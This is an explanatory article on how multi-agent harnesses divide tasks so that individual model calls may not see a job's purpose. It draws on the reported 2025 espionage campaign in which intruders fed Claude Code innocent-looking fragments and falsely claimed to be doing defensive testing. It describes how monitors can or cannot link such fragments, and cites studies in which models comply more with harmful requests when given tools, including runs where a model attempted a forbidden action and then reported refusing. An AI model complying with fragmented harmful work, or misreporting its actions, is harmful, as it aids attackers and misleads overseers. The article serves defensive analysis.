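# How Agent Systems Can Hide a Cyber Campaign's Purpose from the AI Models That Carry It Out

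## How agent systems divide work among model calls

An AI agent system is software that does a job by sending a series of requests to an AI model and acting on the replies. Companies use such systems to fix programs, process invoices and check their own networks for weak points. The software often divides a long job so that each request covers one piece, sometimes with no information about the rest. Most builders do this to get faster or better results, not to hide anything, but attackers have used it too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes intruders who gave Claude Code, the company's coding agent, small tasks that looked innocent and withheld their purpose.

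When every piece of a job looks ordinary, the job's purpose may be evident only in some parts of the system. Which parts those are depends on what a single request contains and which part does the planning.

### What a model call contains

A model call is one request to an AI model and the model's reply. The text in the request, called the context, includes instructions, earlier messages, and the results of earlier actions. The model's only other information is what it learned in training.

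A model "has no memory between calls", according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages each time the user writes a new one. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, programmers who call Claude directly must send the full history with every request because the interface is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests. That history can include replies attributed to Claude that the programmer wrote.

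So the only history available to the model in any one call is what the caller put in the request, and the model has no records of its own to compare it with. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, so that later requests need to include only the new messages. The servers keep a transcript, which expires five minutes after the last request, but the feature adds nothing to the model's own memory.

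### The software around the model

The harness is the ordinary software that builds the context, runs the tools a model calls and determines what happens next. The term has no settled definition. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after one of its staff heard many explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a 2026 conference and could not see why they differed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as synonyms for the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. In this usage, an agent is the harness and the model together.

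*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before sending the user's first message, the harness assembles standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which files the agent may change, any instructions the user has saved, and a line or two about the folder it is working in. The model then replies with either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends all of the text back as a new call. The loop continues until the model answers without requesting a tool, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool requests.

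The operator prompt, which many products call the system prompt, contains standing instructions from whoever builds or runs the application. An instruction file is saved text that the harness loads into the context at the start of each session, so that programmers don't have to explain a project's conventions each time. Either could state what a job is for, but the software doesn't require it.

Many tools sit in separate programs, known as tool servers, which let a model take actions such as searching a database or reading a calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting them. It keeps the full conversation with the host, the application that the user is running, and specifies that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This is a sensible security rule, because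 a weather service doesn't need to read a user's correspondence. It also means that a server that looks up customer records receives the request but little information about the reason for it.

Tool requests became even more separate in July, when Model Context Protocol (2026) released a version of its standard that no longer has its own sessions. Earlier versions had an opening handshake and a session identifier that could link a client's requests. Each request is now independent, and the "client identity" attached to it is, in the published example, a program's name and version number. The maintainers made this change for reliability, since any copy of a server can now answer any request. Builders who need continuity can still link requests by having the server issue a reference, which the model passes back on its next request.

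### Who holds the plan

In a single loop, every call includes the history, so the amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of calls, as Bolin acknowledges. If each call adds one page, a hundred calls send about 5,000 pages in total. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* says that planning and doing the work in the same window is effective for many coding tasks but can fail over longer work.

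Builders therefore add an orchestrator, which divides a job and hands out the pieces to subagents. Subagents are model instances that each get one task and usually a fresh context. A fragment is the piece of the job that a single call receives. The orchestrator may be a model or plain code.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a design in which the orchestrator is a model. This root agent reads the user's request, creates subagents, gives each a bounded task and combines their results. Each subagent has its own context, which OpenAI considers an advantage because it reduces interference between unrelated lines of work. A subagent's context may contain very little about the overall job, but the root agent needs at least the user's description of the job to divide it up.

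Plain code can divide the work instead. A programmer decides on the steps in advance, writes a prompt for each and has a script send them out. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the name "workflows" for systems in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and recommends them for well-defined tasks because they are predictable. (The term is broader than the category described here, because Anthropic also applies it to systems in which a central model breaks down the task.) The simplest kind is prompt chaining, a fixed series of calls in which each works on the output of the one before. The programmer knows what the steps accomplish together, but the script contains only their order, and no model reads the purpose unless the programmer writes it into the prompts.

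Claude Code's "dynamic workflows" fall somewhere in between. Anthropic describes the choice between them and subagents as a matter of "who holds the plan". With subagents, Claude decides turn by turn what to hand out next, and every result comes back into a context window. With a dynamic workflow, a script controls the loop and branching and stores the intermediate results, and Claude's own context receives only the final answer. Claude normally writes the script from the user's description, so a model has read the goal once, at the beginning. But users can also save the script, edit it and run it later on new inputs, and the model that starts the later run may see only a command and a list of those inputs.

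A model-planned design can also hide a campaign's purpose, because the person who types in the planning model's goal can enter a false one.

### One job in six fragments

Suppose someone wants to examine a retailer's computer network and the work divides into six tasks: sort a list of servers, review a configuration, check which logins work, summarise a database, move some files, and write a report. These tasks could be part of a theft, or of a security test in which the retailer has hired a firm to find out, on agreed terms, what a thief could reach.

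The six requests could be worded the same way in both cases, because authorised testers are employed to imitate intruders, and intruders use some of the same tools. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists openly available security-testing tools among those used in the 2025 campaign.

| Fragment | What the call sees | What would separate a test from a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a server list | Machine names and a sorting rule | Whose machines they are, and what the order is for |
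| Review a configuration | One settings file and a request to find weaknesses | Whether the person asking means to repair them |
| Check which logins work | Account details and a system that accepts them | How the person asking came by the details |
| Summarise a database | Column headings and some records | Whether the retailer knows that anyone is reading them |
| Move files | A source and a destination | Who controls the destination |
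| Write a report | Findings from the other five fragments | Who is going to read it |

Some subtasks reveal more about the overall job than others. Sorting a list reveals almost nothing. A careful model might flag a request to check a batch of logins even without other context, and an honest tester should be ready to explain the request. Writing the report reveals the most because it requires the findings from all the other subtasks. Under either design, the call that writes the report contains information about nearly the whole job, but by then the rest of the work is finished.

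If the orchestrator is a model, at least one model receives a prompt such as "examine this retailer's network and report what you find", which shows what the six pieces are for. If the orchestrator is a script, the person who wrote it knows their purpose, but the first five calls don't contain enough information to infer it. Each tool server receives only its own requests. The company that supplies the model receives all six fragments if the harness sends them all there, and it could in principle piece them together. It would first have to establish that separate calls, possibly from different sessions or accounts, belong to the same campaign, which specialists call linking. A campaign is the whole set of actions that serve one attacker's goal, and it may include many targets besides this retailer.

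### Goal, legitimacy and identity

The claim that a model "did not know what it was doing" for the thief is ambiguous. The model may not have known the goal, whether the work was legitimate, or who was behind it, and each possibility requires different evidence.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. For example, a user who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work. A fragment of a task conveys the immediate desire but can hide the final goal entirely. Reading several fragments together can reveal part of that goal. Anyone who saw the retailer's six fragments side by side would recognise an examination of a network, even if no single request used those words.

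Legitimacy depends on whether someone entitled to permit the work did so. Reading more of the fragments does not establish this, because all six are the same in the test and the theft. The evidence that would settle it lies outside the job, such as a contract, an agreed list of systems, or confirmation from the retailer. A statement in the context that the work is authorised is not enough, because a thief can write one as easily as a tester can. Anthropic reported that the intruders of 2025 told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing.

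The context may also not show who the agent's principal is, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow. Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on its models) and users as Claude's principals. Messages in a context are labelled by role, but the labels are weak evidence of who wrote them. Bolin shows that the Codex harness labels saved instructions and the description of the working folder as "user", though the user may have typed neither in that session. The credential that authorises the request is sent in a separate header, while the server builds the model's prompt from the request's body, so the provider can know which account is calling without the model seeing it.

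Delegation makes it harder to tell who a request came from. Instructions may pass from a principal through several agents, called a delegation chain, before they reach the one that acts. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes chains in which a manager stays in charge and calls specialists for bounded tasks, and others in which a specialist takes over the conversation. A request that began with a person and one that a script composed can look alike to the last agent in the chain. Claude Code partly addresses this problem in its own workflows. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews what the subagents do, and Claude Code marks a script's prompts as computed by the script so that the classifier does not count them as requests from the user.

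A model can have any one of these pieces of knowledge without the others. A real security firm that gives its real name and aims may still go beyond the systems its contract covers. In the call that writes the retailer's report, the model can work out the goal without knowing who wants it. A subagent might receive a true statement that the retailer approved the work without learning what the work is. The choice of orchestrator mainly affects whether a model knows the goal. A thief who openly asks a planning model to examine the retailer's network has revealed the goal, but the model still cannot tell from that request whether the retailer agreed or who is asking.

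## What product documentation shows each model call receives

A planning model that has read the goal may or may not pass it on. The information a subagent receives depends on what the orchestrator writes when it hands over the task and on what the harness adds or leaves out. The makers of the main agent products document much of this. Some products start a subagent with almost nothing from the earlier conversation, while others copy all of it.

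### One delegated task in Claude Code

Suppose the security firm hired by the retailer uses Claude Code. A tester spends an hour explaining the contract and its limits, then asks for a review of one settings file. Claude can do the review itself or give it to a subagent. Anthropic's guide to subagents, as of late November 2026, describes what happens when Claude uses a subagent.

Claude writes a task message, and the subagent works from that. The tester's own words go only to Claude, even if the tester asks for a particular subagent by name. Claude may or may not mention the contract in the task message, and the subagent can review a settings file without knowing about the contract.

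Claude Code then automatically gives the subagent its own system prompt, written by whoever defined that type of subagent, and details such as its working folder. It normally also adds the saved instruction files and a snapshot of recent changes to the project's code. If the subagent's definition lists any skills, which are packaged instructions for recurring tasks, Claude Code includes their full text.

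The subagent does not get the conversation, the files Claude has read or the skills Claude has used. It also starts without "auto memory", the notes Claude keeps from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's guide to memory, those notes can include the user's role and expertise, and ongoing work and decisions that Claude could not infer from the code. The notes are one of the few places in the product where information about who is asking, and why, builds up.

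An ordinary subagent can't ask the user questions either, because Claude Code removes the tool for it. If an action needs permission, the user sees a prompt that names the subagent, but the prompt is about that action, not the job. Some subagents can message the main agent, so they may be able to ask it for an explanation. Subagents can also start other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. An explanation of the contract would reach the bottom layer only if three agents in turn included it in the instructions they wrote.

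Only the subagent's final report goes back to Claude. Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates the product's own system messages, labels it as subagent output, and adds a warning that any approval it claims does not carry the user's authority. The subagent's file reads and commands stay in a separate transcript on the user's computer, and Claude Code deletes that transcript after 30 days by default. Until then, the tester's computer has a record of every piece of the job, even if no single model call contained them all.

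### Products that copy the whole conversation

Claude Code has an exception called a fork, a subagent that starts with the entire conversation so far and the same system prompt and tools as its parent. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks where any other subagent would need too much background to be useful. In current versions, Claude can start one without being asked. A fork would have as much of the tester's explanation as the main conversation still contained.

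OpenAI lets the root agent decide how much history to pass on to subagents. Its multi-agent interface also gives every agent standing instructions that developers cannot remove. In the root agent's instructions, the team's purpose is to "fulfill the user's goals", while in a subagent's it is "to complete a task".

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2*, a personal blog post, that Codex copies the full history to a subagent unless the root agent chooses otherwise. Vaughan calls this default a trap because it adds to the cost of each subagent. OpenAI's guide to the interface does not state a default, but its sample hand-over also passes the full history. The difference from Claude Code is easy to miss. When Codex subagents became generally available in March 2026, Willison described them as "very similar" to Claude Code's in *Use subagents and custom agents in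 Codex*.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of software parts for building agents, can limit the context one agent passes to another or pass all of it. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) states the principle that "Every model call and sub-agent sees the minimum context required". When one agent uses another as a tool, the second receives only its instructions and the material it needs. But when one agent transfers control to another, ADK passes the full contents of the first agent's context by default, which fits poorly with the principle. Builders can choose to leave the history out.

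Turning history off may not work as developers expect. In a forum post titled *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a developer reported that turning it off for the second agent in a sequence removed the user's first message but kept the first agent's output. This is one person's report about one configuration, but if it is right, the setting drops the text most likely to state a purpose and keeps the intermediate work.

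| Type of hand-over | What the new agent gets from the earlier conversation |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | Nothing except what Claude puts in the task message |
| Claude Code, fork | All of it |
| Codex, subagent | As much as the root agent chooses; all of it by default, according to Vaughan |
| Google ADK, agent used as a tool | No history, only instructions and selected material |
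| Google ADK, transfer of control | All of it, unless the builder turns this off |

OpenAI's *Subagents* setup guide also describes an experimental Codex feature for large batches. The user supplies a spreadsheet and a prompt with blanks, and Codex starts one worker for each row, filling in the blanks from that row. In OpenAI's example, each worker reviews one component of a website and reports its findings in a fixed format. Codex then gathers the results into a second spreadsheet. This is close to the script-planned design, since every worker gets the same template and the results are combined in a file.

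Copying the whole conversation solves only part of the problem, because a thief's invented explanation travels as easily as the tester's honest one.

The people running these systems may also see less of a hand-over between agents than the models receive. OpenAI's multi-agent interface encrypts the messages between agents in the output that the developer's application receives. That output shows that the root agent created a subagent, but not what it asked the subagent to do. OpenAI's newer service for hosted agent sessions includes messages between agents in its live event stream when they are available. The stream is not a full transcript, but developers can look up each subagent's saved history afterwards.

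### Ordinary reasons for keeping contexts apart

Lin gives several reasons for isolating subagents. Cost and delay grow with the amount of text in each call, irrelevant logs and old results can distract a model, and a long enough job overflows even the largest context window. Using several agents makes these problems worse. If a root agent passes its full history to a subagent and that subagent does the same, the amount of text grows very quickly, and the last agents in the chain read mostly about other agents' tasks.

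OpenAI's *Subagents*, an introduction to the concepts behind the Codex feature, uses the term "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under test logs and command output. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large project. This requires finding out how an existing service handles logins and whether a function for formatting dates already exists. Neither search requires the project's full background, and doing them in the main session would fill it with text nobody will look at again.

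Another reason for separate contexts is speed, because they let subagents work without waiting for one another. Claude Code allows 20 subagents to run at once by default. Google's *Subagents have arrived in Gemini CLI* describes a similar arrangement in Google's coding agent for the command-line interface (CLI). A subagent may make dozens of tool calls, but the main agent receives a single response at the end, which keeps it "focused on the big picture".

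So legitimate systems produce many requests that don't include a reason for the work. A missing reason is therefore weaker evidence of a bad motive, because the programmer's date-formatting search would lack one too.

Vendors' advice shows that isolation causes problems in some legitimate work. Anthropic suggests keeping a job in the main conversation when its stages share a lot of context, as planning, writing and testing a program often do. It also warns that a new subagent may need time to gather background. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before. Google warns that agents editing code in parallel can overwrite each other's changes.

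Claude Code starts its built-in subagents for searching and planning without the project's instruction files, to save time and money. Anthropic reasons that the main agent still has those instructions when it reads the subagents' results. If a searching subagent must itself follow an instruction, such as ignoring a certain folder, the user has to ask Claude to repeat it in the task message. A user who doesn't know this may assume that the subagent already has the instruction.

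Passing on more text can also cause errors. Lin explains that models treat a conversation as one between a user and a single assistant, so an agent that inherits another agent's messages may mistake the earlier work for its own. Google's kit rewrites those messages during a transfer to show that they came from another agent. Until a recent version, Claude Code had the opposite problem. A subagent could forget its own latest work if Claude contacted it just after it finished.

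This evidence consists of design advice and bug fixes. It shows that hand-overs lose information that matters in legitimate work, but not how often this happens.

### How instruction files and operator prompts reach a call

Among the texts that a harness adds, the instruction file travels furthest. Claude Code calls its version CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads files named AGENTS.md. Because subagents often receive these files too, a sentence about the purpose of a project could reach nearly every call if someone put it there. (Attackers have used such files too.)

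Anthropic advises limiting the instruction file to facts that Claude needs in every session, such as how to build the program and where its parts are. In an example from Google's *Building managed agents*, the operator prompt gives the agent the role of data analyst, the instruction file specifies the charting software, and the user asks for slides about a quarter's revenue. The agent can make the slides without learning who they are for.

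An organisation can install a Claude Code instruction file for all its staff, each user can have a personal one, and a project can have its own. The harness joins these files into one text, starting with the broadest. No file overrides another, and if two conflict, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". The text arrives as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes it as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee that it will.

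Codex also joins its instruction files, from a project's top folder down to the current one, but OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* says that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. Within a single folder, a special override file replaces the ordinary one. When files from different folders conflict, the model receives both rules, and the later one takes precedence only if the model gives it more weight.

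By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the current folder or any folder above it, so the same project can give different instructions to different agents. People and models can also get different versions of the same file, because Claude Code removes certain comments before loading it. If a maintainer explained the project's purpose in such a comment, a colleague who opened the file would see the explanation, but Claude would not receive it at startup.

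Subagents also vary in what they inherit. Most Claude Code subagents receive all the instruction files that the main conversation loads. The exceptions are the built-in searching and planning subagents and any that a user has defined to start without the files, though these user-defined subagents usually still get the organisation's file. OpenAI's guides to subagents and to AGENTS.md don't make clear whether a Codex subagent gets the project's instructions. According to the guides, a custom agent has its own instructions and takes settings such as its model and tool servers from the parent unless its definition specifies them.

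Operator prompts are less likely to reach subagents. An ordinary Claude Code subagent receives its own system prompt instead of the main one. A developer who wants every subagent to receive the same standing text has to use a separate option, which is available when Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, text that a user appends to the main system prompt lasts only for that one run.

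A purpose can also be lost within a single long session. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Claude Code then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may disappear. The tester's account of the contract would therefore be more likely to survive compaction if it were in that file.

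Restrictions enforced by code don't depend on what a model call receives. Claude Code's permission rules can block a command whatever Claude decides, and they apply inside subagents. The security firm could use them to help keep its agents within the agreed limits, and the rules would apply to a subagent even if it received no information about the contract.

### What tools reveal and conceal

To a model, a tool consists of its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. One of OpenAI's code samples offers the model a tool called "get_proposal", which accepts one of two proposal names and returns an estimate in weeks and a level of risk. A few lines of the developer's program produce that result by looking up the name in a small table. Those lines are not part of the request, so the model would have received the same description if the developer had connected the tool to a live database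 or had it return invented figures.

Tool servers can also do things that their tool descriptions don't show. In the retailer's case, a tool for looking up customers might query the live database, a test copy or a file that someone stole last month. The model receives only the records. They might look real, but the description won't establish where they came from or whether the server also sends a copy elsewhere.

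The main agent may receive less information about a tool than the subagent using it. Claude Code lets a user attach a tool server to only one subagent, so that the tool descriptions don't take up space in the main conversation. The main agent then has the user's account of the goal but no list of those tools, while the subagent has the tools and only a summary of the task. In OpenAI's hosted sessions, subagents automatically inherit the main agent's tool servers and the credentials for them, even when they don't receive the user's explanation of the goal.

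However, tool results can give a subagent a good deal of information that its task message left out. The settings file it reviews may include the retailer's name. OpenAI's hosted subagents share a file system with the main agent, and a Claude Code subagent normally starts in the same folder as the main conversation. If the tester saved the contract in that file system or folder, a subagent with a tool for reading files could find it. A description of the subagent's starting context cannot show whether the model would look for it.

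### Software outside the documentation

These guides describe the products' defaults and settings, but a harness that someone writes separately could send every model the whole plan or just one line of it. Even in a documented product, the user can write the subagent's definition and the instruction files, and the loading process doesn't check whether they are true. An investigator needs the attacker's own files or the provider's records of the calls to find out what the attacker's models received.

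## What comparisons of chat and agent use show about signs of intent

When a person types to a chatbot, their wording, next question and response to a refusal can all hint at what they want. Much of this evidence disappears when software writes the requests, but agents may find other signs of intent in the machines and files they work with, which a person might never mention in a chat. When researchers give models the same openly harmful request in both forms, the models usually refuse less often when they have tools, even though the intent is equally clear.

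### Signs of intent in a conversation

Suppose the thief who wants the retailer's data asks a chatbot for help, one message at a time. The clearest sign of intent would be a stated reason, and the model can ask for one. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier than previous models did, for instance by asking what an artifact is for before making it. In an automated system, someone can write a reason into the prompts, but the software then repeats the same sentence in every call, and a subagent that can't question the user can't test the reason.

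Follow-up questions show what a person plans to do with an answer. Someone who asks how a shop stores its customer records, and then asks how much those records would sell for, has revealed a motive. A single agent loop keeps both questions in its history. If the harness gives each step to a fresh subagent, each model call contains only one step. An attacker may not even need to ask a model the second question, because a script already contains the plan.

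According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, attackers rarely give up after one refusal; they reframe the request, adopt personas and escalate gradually. An honest user may also rephrase a request, but a new justification for every attempt is a warning sign. A harness can retry by a fixed rule, without any sign of frustration. The next call contains the earlier refusal only if the harness includes it.

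A model can also notice a change of story only when both versions are in the same context. A user who claims to be a student in one message and a security manager in the next gives the model a reason for doubt. A script that inserts the same explanation every time produces no such contradiction.

Tone, such as anger at a former employer, is a weak sign of intent even in chat, because people with harmful aims can write politely. In automated systems, the person's tone seldom reaches the model doing the work. A template has the tone of whoever wrote it, and when a planning model writes the task messages, the subagent reads that model's prose instead of the person's.

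Of the signs of intent, the account's history is the least affected by a move from chat to agent use, because the provider has it whether a person or a program writes the requests. An attacker who uses several accounts splits this history among them. The model usually doesn't have the history, even in chat.

A longer conversation gives the model more signs of intent but also gives the attacker more attempts. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over several turns on 15 closed models. Cisco, where both researchers work, reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single prompt and 24.68% over several turns. The rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2–4% to 11–16% for the Claude models.

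Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a related weakness. In long conversations, the model sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

### Signs that agent use adds

An agent can see evidence about a target that a chat might never contain, because it needs access to the thing it works on. The thief can ask a chatbot about servers in general, but an agent that reviews the retailer's settings has to open the actual file, which may contain real machine names and the staff's email addresses. The agent's folder may also hold notes on other targets or data from an earlier theft. None of this evidence settles whether the retailer agreed to the review.

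Software may also send requests at regular intervals, day and night, or send hundreds that differ only in a machine name. These patterns across requests are good evidence of automation and can show its scale, such as the same review running against 80 retailers, but they are poor evidence of malice because a Codex user who processes a spreadsheet also sends one near-identical request per row.

Tool requests have a fixed format, so rules can check them more easily than prose. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 20 such rules for a set of simulated tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. One type of rule fires when a required approval field is empty or contains text claiming a bypass. The rules fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. The researchers designed the rules for tools they had chosen, so a company that monitors unfamiliar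 tools would probably see a higher false-positive rate.

### Who can see which signs

A model, a provider's monitor and a human reviewer can have very different views of the same activity. The table below assumes a system that hides a lot from the model by keeping the plan in a script and starting every call with a fresh context.

| Sign | The model, in one call | The provider's monitor | A human reviewer at the provider |
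|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Only if the harness includes it | In any call that contains it | Can also check it with outside sources |
| Follow-up questions and reactions to a refusal | No | If it reads the calls in order | If the records still exist |
| Change of story | No | If it links the sessions | If someone has linked the sessions |
| Tone | The script's tone | The script's tone | The script's tone, unless the person also used chat |
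| Account history | No | If it has access to account records | Yes |
| Host names, data and files | Whatever is in this call | Whatever the harness has sent to the provider | The same, and can find out who owns them |
| Timing and repetition | No | If it counts requests across calls | Usually as a summary |

A monitor that reads one call at a time has no more context than the model. One that can search account records may detect that machine names from 80 retailers have appeared within a week. Neither monitor can read files that stay on the attacker's computer.

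Human reviewers can go further, for example by contacting the retailer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of whole operations that the company's investigators disrupted. But people can't read millions of requests, so they depend on monitors and tips to find what to review. Researchers outside the company may depend on an attacker's mistake. For example, Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers had exposed by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

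Agent use usually reveals less to the model about the person than chat does, but it can reveal more to the provider about the targets and the scale of the work.

### Experiments that present one request in both forms

A model may also fail to act on the signs of intent available to it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people reworded the prompts, though the model refused the same requests in chat. Newer studies cover more models and try to identify which part of the change from chat to agent use matters.

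In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) took complete harmful requests from AgentHarm, an earlier test set that pairs such requests with simulated tools. They moved each request from chat to agent use in steps, keeping its wording but changing the operator prompt, the available tools and an added instruction. The table gives the refusal rates of eight open models as percentages.

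| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent-style operator prompt, no tools | Tools available, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
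| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

The agent-style operator prompt made little difference by itself. Refusals fell in all eight models once tools were available, and fell further when the models were told to use one. Refusal rates in chat did not reliably predict refusal rates with tools. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B refused almost equally often in chat, but the larger model refused much less often when told to act. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in how they measured refusal. They used another model to judge the chat replies, but in the tool conditions they used a program that looked for calls to the harmful tools.

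Gupta and colleagues tested five open models on 384 matched sets of harmful requests, each with a chat version and tool versions. For requests that a model refused in chat, they measured how often the same model made an unsafe tool call on the matching tool version. Under ordinary tool prompts, the rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions didn't, so wording may account for part of the difference between chat and tool behavior.

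More capable models showed a smaller gap in a different kind of test. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests with pictures, such as a question about how to pickpocket the person shown. The tools could only examine the picture, for example by zooming in or reading text, so the harm was in the answer whether or not the model used them. With tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 68.7%, is the relative increase in one model's failure rate on one benchmark, from 24.9% to 42.0%.

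Cartagena and Teixeira compared models' words with their actions in the same run. The models had tools in every condition, although Gupta and colleagues describe the study as a comparison of plain chat with tool use. The study covers six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 17,420 runs in fields such as medicine and finance. In some runs, the operator prompt told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Even in those runs, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which the model attempted the forbidden action and then refused the request in its final message. A reviewer who read only the final messages would have counted those cases as refusals.

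Anthropic's recent figures cover newer models, but they don't allow a matched comparison. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful single messages when it had no operator prompt. As an agent, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code and 85.7% of harmful tasks on a simulated computer. The chat test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, while the Claude Code test runs 61 requests ten times each, all about cyber misuse. The chat test also gives credit for a safe reply that doesn't refuse. Opus 5 refused 93.8% of the computer tasks but only 83.6% of the coding requests, which shows how much the choice of tasks can matter.

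Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports results from October for the same two agent tests. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the malicious coding requests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, and Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2%. On the 112 computer tasks, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each refused 79.5%, and Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the results measure the models alone. They still show that recent models sometimes comply with plainly harmful instructions.

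### Why models refuse less often with tools

One explanation is that developers have mostly used conversations to teach models to refuse. The technology news site The Decoder quotes Anthropic's account of misuse by Claude Opus 4.6 that was rare or absent in text-only tests. Anthropic concluded that its "standard alignment training measures are likely less effective in GUI settings", where the model operates a computer through its screen.

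Measurements inside models are consistent with this. Rodríguez and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests to find a pattern that tracks harmfulness. When applied to tool requests, the same pattern ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. So the models still had information about the harm. But at the same strength of this pattern, they were less likely to refuse when they had tools, especially if the pattern was weak.

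Gupta and colleagues found that a similar signal, which predicts refusal, was weaker in tool use than in chat in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the models stopped calling tools altogether. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

Neither study shows that training on chat caused the difference. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether it comes from initial training, safety training, training in tool use or some combination. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with examples of refusing requests during tool use and one without. Low refusal rates in agent use can rise from one model generation to the next. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the malicious coding requests, while Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% and also helped with more of the permitted ones.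 Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement.

Another explanation is that long technical contexts take up the model's attention, so the original request has less influence on its answer. Takehi and colleagues found more failures in runs with more tool calls. This is weak evidence, because a model that is going to refuse would probably make fewer tool calls anyway. In a stronger test, they repeated the original request and picture just before the final answer, which reduced the failure rate by 7.6% on average. They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture. The failure rate barely changed, from 34.0% to 34.2%, so the zoomed view itself probably did not lead models to answer.

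Attention can't be the whole explanation, because Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusals dropped as soon as tools were available, before any tool results had accumulated. The tool descriptions made the context somewhat longer, but a drop this early is hard to explain by a long job gradually burying the request. In longer runs, the effect that Takehi and colleagues measured may add to this early drop.

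Missing information about the requester is unlikely to explain these gaps. In the experiments, the chatbot and the agent receive essentially the same request, and the chatbot gets no extra facts about the requester. This information may still matter a great deal in real use, where chat users often explain themselves and scripted requests often include no explanation. To measure its effect, researchers would have to keep the tools the same and change only what the context says about the requester.

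*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) comes closest to such a test, though it covers ordinary bank transfers with a $1,000 limit instead of malicious requests. Some prompts claimed administrative authority to override the limit. With tools, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the limit less often when the prompt made this claim (44% of runs) than when it made a plain request (63%). But Mistral 7B did so more often with the claim (26%) than with a plain request (0%).

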